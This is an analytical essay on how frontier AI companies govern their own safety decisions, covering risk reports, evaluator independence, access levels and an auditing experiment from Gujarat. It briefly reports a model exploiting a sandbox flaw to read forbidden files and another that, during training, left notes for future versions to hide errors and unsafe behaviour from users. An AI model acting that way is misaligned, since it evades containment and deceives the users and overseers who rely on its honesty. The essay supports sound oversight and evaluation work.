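# Weaknesses of self-governance at frontier AI companies: evaluator access, redacted risk reports and leadership override of safety teams

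## How frontier AI companies govern their own safety decisions

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company deploys a new model, someone has to find out what the model can do, judge whether it could cause serious harm, and decide what precautions to take. At present the company does most of this itself. This is usually called self-governance, because the developer writes, interprets and applies the safety rules that bind it, and can change them.

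Developers set out their safety rules in a safety framework, a published policy that names the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then require. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the research institute GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and confines it to catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy's central table lists capabilities that would call for stronger protection, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. For each capability, the table gives what Anthropic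 plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, though Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations itself.

Safety decisions involve much the same roles at each frontier AI company. A safety team tests models and designs protections. A group of senior staff, or a single designated officer, reviews the team's work. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision. A board of directors, sometimes through a committee, oversees that decision. A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company, may test the model or review the company's reasoning, usually at the company's invitation.

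### One model's path to release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in some high-risk fields, went only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes most of the process that led to their release.

Testing starts during training. Anthropic tests snapshots of the model taken along the way, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly calls for testers to use a version that almost never refuses, together with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). They are to treat the score as a lower bound, since users may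 later find ways to get more out of the model. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests in-house. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model's ability to carry out AI research, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. An outside partner also noticed the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it during a test, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic itself rated the incident low in severity.

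The next step is to compare the model's capabilities with the framework's thresholds. On weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held the second conclusion "with some uncertainty".

Judging whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research takes a lot of estimation, even though the definition looks exact. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency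 each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9 = 81 (not 18). Someone has to estimate the baseline, decide whether the current trend is twice as steep, and work out how much of the difference comes from AI systems and how much from extra staff or hardware. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers.

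Next the company chooses safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological protections as its predecessor. In cybersecurity, where the new model was more capable, Anthropic set its classifiers (automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers) with a wider margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. The danger that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes the typical process as a capabilities stage followed by a safeguards stage, both carried out by internal teams. The second stage ends with the question of whether the residual risk is acceptable.

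At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the periodic risk assessment and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then make the final determination and share it with the board. The same officer approves decisions to release a model. At OpenAI, under the framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the outcome. After the decision, each company publishes its account in a form it controls.

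Decisions about internal use also matter, because a company can have its own staff use a model long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that was apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model of the time and that Anthropic did not intend to release. In its policy, which covers internal use, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days after the company itself determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

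### System cards and risk reports

The published record consists mainly of two kinds of document. One is the system card, which accompanies a particular model at launch and reports the developer's test results. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including weapons-related tests and coding benchmark scores.

A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much danger a developer's models pose at a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, even if it has no new model to launch. The report must cover all its publicly available models and certain internal ones. It must describe how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what guards against it, how much risk remains, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Test scores alone don't settle these questions, which is the main reason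 for having a separate report.

The name "risk report" goes back to a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the chance that Anthropic's models might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because it can imply that the developer has shown risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They aimed to describe the level of risk as they saw it. That choice was candid, but it also means that a risk report has no built-in threshold for acceptable risk.

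Anthropic published the first report under its present policy in February 2026. In the current report, dated 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios.

### What the law adds

Companies first adopted their safety frameworks voluntarily. According to GovAI, the frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

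California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework or face a civil penalty. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can choose to meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories submit their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary where one is needed. The Act as originally passed gave the Commission power to fine these providers from 2 August 2026.

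These are real obligations, but they leave most of the content to the developer. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it covers much smaller harms than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But among the capability levels that trigger action, the top tier for cyberattacks repeats, nearly word for word, the "Critical" level that OpenAI had already written for itself. OpenAI also still determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator can ask whether the company has a framework and follows it, but the company mostly decides whether the thresholds are in the right place.

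### One party in every role

Anthropic produced most of the safety evidence on Mythos 5.1, judged it against thresholds it had written, approved the release, and chose what the public could read about the process. It also earns the revenue from the model. OpenAI's framework puts OpenAI in the same position. Even subtle commercial pressure can matter here, because the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed know that the product can ship on time if they find that it hasn't.

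Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy is an early, low-stakes example of self-governance. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" mentioned in the policy, a margin meant to give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic concluded that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and revised the policy to account for the difficulty with the buffer.

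Each of those changes has a decent reason. Rushing tests makes them worse, and Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict buffers with confidence. It also disclosed the whole list voluntarily. Still, Anthropic itself found that it had failed to meet the rule, judged how serious the failure was, and then rewrote the rule.

Developers have a case for assessing safety internally. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that no technical standards yet exist for tests of this kind. In its view, outside assessment can complement internal processes but cannot replace them. These are good reasons for the company to produce much of the evidence, but weaker reasons for letting it be the only judge of that evidence. Anthropic seems to agree, writing in its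 policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. However, it declines to hold itself to the industry-wide standard while its competitors ignore that standard.

These weaknesses are structural: they come from the way a company divides up its roles, and they can let errors through even when everyone is honest. They do not imply bad faith, which would mean that someone knowingly hides a result, bends a test or ignores a rule. Suppose three reviewers examine a safety claim and each has a 50% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in eight. If they share the same data, deadline, employer and assumptions, and therefore always miss the same things, all three miss it half the time. Reviewers inside a real company fall somewhere between these extremes. Neither dismissing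 a dishonest executive nor proving that the executives are honest solves this problem.

A possible example appeared in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company disclosed that its contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted that long even though Anthropic's policy treats such filters as a central protection. Anthropic's decision to disclose it, and to raise its own risk rating in the same report, suggests that the company was not trying to deceive the public, but readers cannot tell from one disclosure how many other gaps went unnoticed.

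Outside review has so far produced mixed results. METR endorsed the 2025 pilot report's estimate of the level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence, according to Bowman and colleagues. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This finding does not show that the risk is high, and it is not evidence of deceit. Even capable people who check their own reasoning can be expected to find an inadequate argument convincing occasionally.

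## What makes an evaluator independent, and how dependence can bias its findings

METR had an advantage over Anthropic's own reviewers when it judged the February report because it had neither written the argument nor built the model. But Anthropic had invited METR, supplied the non-public material it worked from, and was free not to invite it again. Whether these ties are a concern depends on what "independent" means.

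An evaluator can be defined as independent of a developer to the extent that the developer cannot make it better or worse off depending on what it finds. Developers can do this in at least six ways: choosing who evaluates them, paying the evaluator, granting or ending its access, sharing ownership with it, controlling what it publishes, and hiring its staff afterwards. An evaluator can be free of one of these ties but depend heavily on the developer through another, so simply calling it independent or not usually leaves out relevant information.

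### The parts of independence

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts see this as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The choice matters even if the company doesn't pay the evaluator, because a company that dislikes one evaluator's approach can go to another.

Payment is the most familiar way an evaluator can depend on a company. A fee that depends on the result is the worst arrangement. A flat fee is better, but it still gives the evaluator a reason to want to be hired again. METR avoids both by relying on donations and accepting no compensation for its evaluations, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

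Yet the companies let METR work with unreleased models and give it free tokens (the units in which companies meter and bill the use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". So METR passes the test on payment but at least partly fails the test on access, because an organisation that studies the most capable models needs the companies to let it see them.

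The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, has roughly the opposite profile. A firm of its size presumably doesn't need access to Anthropic's models to survive, but it has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred it to the press releases.

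An evaluator that owns equity in a developer has a direct interest in the developer's share price, which a bad finding could lower. A developer's competitor can also hold a stake in the evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Any bias from Anthropic's stake would presumably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't show whether it does.

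A financially independent evaluator may still be unable to report its findings if the company controls what it can publish. Anthropic has agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings, though it can redact passages. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need the company's approval to publish.

An evaluator's independence also depends on where its staff expect to work next and on their friendships. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure that one of the evaluators on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR has also disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts AI company employees, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Such ties would be hard to avoid when staffing an evaluator. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has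 worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists "methodological independence" among the things that outside assessment can add. This is valuable because an outsider with its own tests may catch what the company's tests miss. But a contractor can be independent in its methods and still badly need the next contract.

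### The argument from dependence

The worry about dependent evaluators is easiest to assess when laid out as an argument:

1. The developer can decline to work with the evaluator again.
2. The evaluator wants to work with the developer again.
3. Adverse findings make that less likely.
4. The evidence leaves room for judgement, so an honest evaluator could reach more than one conclusion.
5. Therefore, over many evaluations, findings lean in the developer's favour.

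Dependence can bias an evaluator's findings without anyone lying. When the evidence leaves several answers defensible, the evaluator only has to find the one the developer prefers slightly more convincing. Pleasing the developer would require misreporting only if the evidence pointed to a single, unwelcome answer.

Developers can decline third-party evaluation. No law required it when NPR looked into the question in September 2026, and NPR reported that the EU's AI Act recommends it without requiring it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but was given only four. Under the evaluators' own standard, evaluations often need 20 or more.

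In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic has separately committed to stronger outside assessment. After these public promises, a company that dropped all its evaluators would be expected to explain why, but replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one would attract much less notice.

METR's disclosure suggests that evaluators want companies to ask them back. A nonprofit evaluator's mission may offer some protection against bias, since staff who took the job because they worry about dangerous AI may rather lose a partner than conceal a danger. But a mission can also strengthen the desire for access. An evaluator that believes its presence makes the company safer has a respectable reason to soften one report so that it can stay involved for the next five.

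Public funding also makes an evaluator only partly independent. A tax-funded government institute does not rely on the company to pay its staff, but it still needs the company's consent to test a model unless it has legal power to demand one. Donations have the same limit. They are also unpredictable and too small to support a large field of evaluators, as a Tech Policy Press essay argued in proposing a common fund.

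The premise that an evaluator loses access for reporting adverse findings looks weakest on the present evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) published the review in which it found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. METR expected the company to revise the public report, and it published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix showing readers what had changed after Anthropic responded. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access, and in October it started to give METR employee-like access, close to that of a staff member doing the same work.

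METR later published more findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In November, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at around twice the rate of a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, replied in a post that METR had had "complete independence" and that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post.

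This is evidence against the premise, but it comes from one evaluator and one company. Anthropic relies on its reputation for caution, so dropping METR after a critical review would have hurt it more than it would hurt most developers. The public would see little sign of it if a company quietly stopped using an evaluator, or if an evaluator toned down its findings in advance. A harder test would be for METR to conclude, a week before a model's launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

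Evaluations of frontier AI leave a great deal of room for judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Evaluators have little latitude in scoring a fixed set of test questions but a lot in deciding whether catastrophic risk is "low", which is the kind of judgement that boards and governments most want.

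The usual argument that reputation keeps evaluators honest depends on someone being able to discover when an evaluator has gone easy on a developer. An evaluator known to do this would become worthless to the public and, before long, to developers, who want an endorsement that people believe. Outsiders will find it hard to detect in this case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

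People may not discover that an evaluator is lenient over time, either. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50. On average, nothing happens in 98 years out of 100, and the evaluator looks fine. Weather forecasters have a stronger reason to protect their reputations by being accurate, because people can check their forecasts every day.

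So the argument identifies a pressure and its direction, but gives very little indication of its size. Other pressures may push the opposite way. For example, a donor who gave money because he fears AI may prefer an alarming report to a dull one.

### Bias from selection alone

A developer can also get favourable findings when no evaluator responds to incentives. Suppose five honest evaluators estimate the same risk. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ, so each evaluator is right on average. The developer learns their estimates, perhaps from pilot projects, and hires the evaluator whose estimate is lowest.

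The expected value of the lowest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution is

n ∫ x φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. For n = 5 this comes to about −1.16. The estimate that the public sees is therefore 1.16σ too low on average. If the true risk is 10 on some scale and σ is 3, the hired evaluator will report about 6.5. It will understate the risk in 31 cases out of 32, since it does so unless all five evaluators happen to err upwards.

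The expected error rises from 0.56σ when a developer can choose between two evaluators to 1.54σ when it can choose among ten. Nearly everyone in the field wants more evaluators, but having more would increase the bias if developers could still choose among them.

The example unrealistically assumes that developers see an evaluator's answer before hiring it, when they usually see only its earlier work. If a developer chooses the evaluator with the most lenient record, the expected error in the developer's favour is r × 1.16σ, where r is the correlation between leniency in the earlier work and error in the new estimate. The bias is 0.58σ at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 0, where past leniency doesn't predict the new error. Its size therefore depends on whether some evaluators consistently find ambiguous evidence less worrying than others do. Some probably do, given how much evaluators' methods and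 outlooks differ.

People often suggest using several evaluators at once. In the example, if all five publish, the average of their estimates has no bias and its standard deviation falls to σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. This works only if they answer the same question and the developer cannot choose whose findings the public hears. Anthropic's arrangements in October 2026 looked more like a division of labour, which provides only one outside opinion on each part of the subject. METR had been reviewing the material on automated research, and SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

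Knowing that an evaluator is honest does not let an outsider rule out that the company chose it for its leniency. This does not imply that Anthropic or OpenAI chooses evaluators that way. Anthropic gave its deepest access to an organisation that had publicly called one of the company's arguments inadequate, which is the opposite of what selection for leniency would predict.

### The Gujarat experiment

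The Indian state of Gujarat provides an unusually direct test of what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. Since 1996 the state had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit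 of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking the pollution measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
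- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, covering a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

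Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old arrangement, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

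Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate reports.

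A finding especially relevant to AI comes from the 15 of the 34 audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, and the effect on reported pollution remained. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants that could not hire or fire them, so the effect was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

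The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. They also think the changes depend on one another, since back-checks alone, for example, would do little if a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work from plants.

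### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the Gujarat plants, AI developers choose their examiners and decide whether to have them back. The results there also cast doubt on whether certification, rotation and threats of disqualification are enough, since the state had all three. However, Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators, whose problem is more likely to be slanted judgement. They also publish at least some of their work under their own names, and METR, for one, takes no fee from the companies. I would be surprised to find a rate of false reports close to 29% among them.

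The remedy is also harder to apply to AI. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, and someone can rerun a test of an AI model's capabilities in much the same way, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by measuring it. Random assignment also needs a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, while Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the whole world. Those organisations specialise in different things. Finally, the Gujarat plants cut their pollution because a regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity, and more truthful reports would have achieved less without a regulator with those powers.

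Credit rating agencies are closer to AI evaluators in one respect, because they judge future risk. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency for their ratings, while investors paid the other. The gap between the two sets of ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is what we would expect if dependence biases ratings, which analysts can slant without making up any figures.

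### The standards proposed for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce were early adopters. Its one firm rule on independence is that the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The standard handles most other ties through disclosure. For example, evaluators state on a checklist whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

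Bak-Coleman thinks this leaves large gaps. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The answer on METR's checklist was "No" even though one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that the ban on control does not expressly cover competitors of the developer under evaluation, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

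These criticisms of the standard's wording are fair, and most would be easy to fix. They don't show that any particular finding was biased, and METR's disclosure of the job talks went further than the checklist question required. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because a developer can reward a favorable report by inviting the evaluator back, and no form the evaluator fills in can prevent that.

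The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, went further than AEF-1. Its more than 100 signatories, some of them staff of evaluation organisations, asked that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators they embed. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. The signatories wanted evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including through funding arrangements that would make them confident they could survive an unflattering report. But the letter's five conditions still let developers choose their evaluators.

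*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It also proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

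Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could do a good deal of other business with Anthropic without depending on it, and so meet Anthropic's dependence criterion but fail the one in the Forum's letter, even though Anthropic's sounds stricter. METR has no such business, but it is open to interpretation whether an organisation that needs Anthropic's models for its work is "operationally dependent" on the company, and for now Anthropic decides how to interpret the term.

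Cooling-off periods and bans on outside business also shrink the pool of eligible evaluators. The field is so small that a rule barring everyone who has worked at a frontier developer, has a friend there or might take a job there would exclude many of the people able to do the work. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a researcher who is talking to Anthropic about a job explain the technical evidence while colleagues without such ties decide what it means.

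## What evaluators are allowed to see, and what they can conclude from it

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time. That works for tests of what a model can do. Judging how a company behaves also requires talking to the people who work there, so it helps to divide access more finely:

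- The version of the model. A developer can offer the version it plans to release, a helpful-only version without safeguards, or checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A finding about one version may not hold for another.
- The model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as the chain of thought. Evaluators who can read the raw text have a better chance of telling a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back.
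- The model's internals. These include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input).
- Training data. Knowing which topics the developer filtered out helps an evaluator guess what the model may have learned.
- Documents, such as internal test results and safety procedures. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6.
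- Staff. Employees often know which tests went wrong and which concerns nobody wrote down.
- Time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.
- Computing power. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can afford 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. With 3,000 attempts the figure falls to 5%.

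### Three levels of access and the claims they support

Charnock and colleagues combine their three parts into access levels, which they call AL1, AL2 and AL3.

AL1 is "black-box" access. Evaluators can question the model and read its answers and chain of thought, but they cannot look inside it. They can also test checkpoints and the helpful-only version, switch off the safety filters, and see the developer's standing instructions to the model. The developer tells them in general terms what its own tests found. At this level, evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, since one clear demonstration is enough. Supporting a claim that the model lacks the capability is much harder, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 provides only basic assurance, which might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk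 model.

AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, so evaluators can judge more reliably what a determined user could achieve. They also see log-probabilities, the likelihoods that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. With these, an evaluator can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without generating thousands of samples. The developer also describes its own testing methods in detail. This level suits a new model significantly more capable than the last.

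Evaluators with AL3 ("white-box") access have more than 20 business days to read and alter the model's activations, inspect its safety filters directly, and study the developer's full internal test reports and transcripts. This lets them look inside the model for signs of deception that never appear in its answers, and check whether the developer reported its results accurately. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results. However, as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), so the evidence that these methods work better comes from models anyone can download.

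The levels are meant to match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The match is the researchers' own interpretation, and they relied on public information about the access companies provide. They think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 today.

More access doesn't always help an evaluator who lacks the time to use it or the tools to elicit what the model can do. A large set of internal reports is of little use to someone with four days to read it, and OpenAI points out that standard testing software can understate a model's capabilities.

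None of the three levels of access would let an evaluator confirm that a company follows its own safety rules. A researcher could see all of a model's weights and activations and still not know whether a manager had ignored a warning.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and the evaluator's test never flags a safe model but catches only half of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous. The test catches 50 of them and passes the other 950 models, 50 of which are dangerous. A model that passes therefore still has a 50/950, or 5.3%, chance of being dangerous.

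With better access, the evaluator might catch nine dangerous models in ten. The test would then pass 910 models, including 10 dangerous ones, and the remaining chance would be 1.1%. In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test and d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Both evaluators could truthfully write that they had found no evidence of danger, though the remaining risk is almost five times as high in one case as in the other. A reader who doesn't know what access each evaluator had cannot tell the two reports apart.

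In practice nobody knows d, so evaluators have to estimate it from how well their methods work elsewhere. Adding tests helps only if they don't all miss the same things, as with a company's own reviewers. A second, independent test that also catches half of dangerous models would cut the remaining chance that the model is dangerous from 5.3% to 2.7%. That is a reason to value a new kind of access over another week of the same access.

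It is generous to assume that a test raises no false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones but also flags a tenth of the safe ones. It will flag 50 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so only 36% of its alarms will be correct. Developers can fairly complain about such a test. Charnock and colleagues note that better access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators would have the time and information to rerun a suspicious test and find out what caused the result.

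### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a release, and even then evaluators may not get to test the version the public will use. In April 2026, OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and said its own testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could not properly verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). More time does not fully solve this, because a developer may keep changing the model while evaluators work.

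A test of the final version can also miss problems that arise during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Later training might remove such a habit or only teach the model to show it less often. An evaluator who sees only the finished model will have trouble telling which happened, but one with the checkpoints and training records can look for when the behaviour appeared and what the developer was rewarding at the time.

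Apollo Research, a research organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes that outsiders review training runs and publish their conclusions but not the sensitive material behind them. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting deception takes skills that building models doesn't, and that one specialist organisation could spread the cost of acquiring them over several developers. Sharing the cost this way would work only if such reviews became normal across the industry. Apollo would stand to gain from that, since it would be one of the organisations carrying out the reviews.

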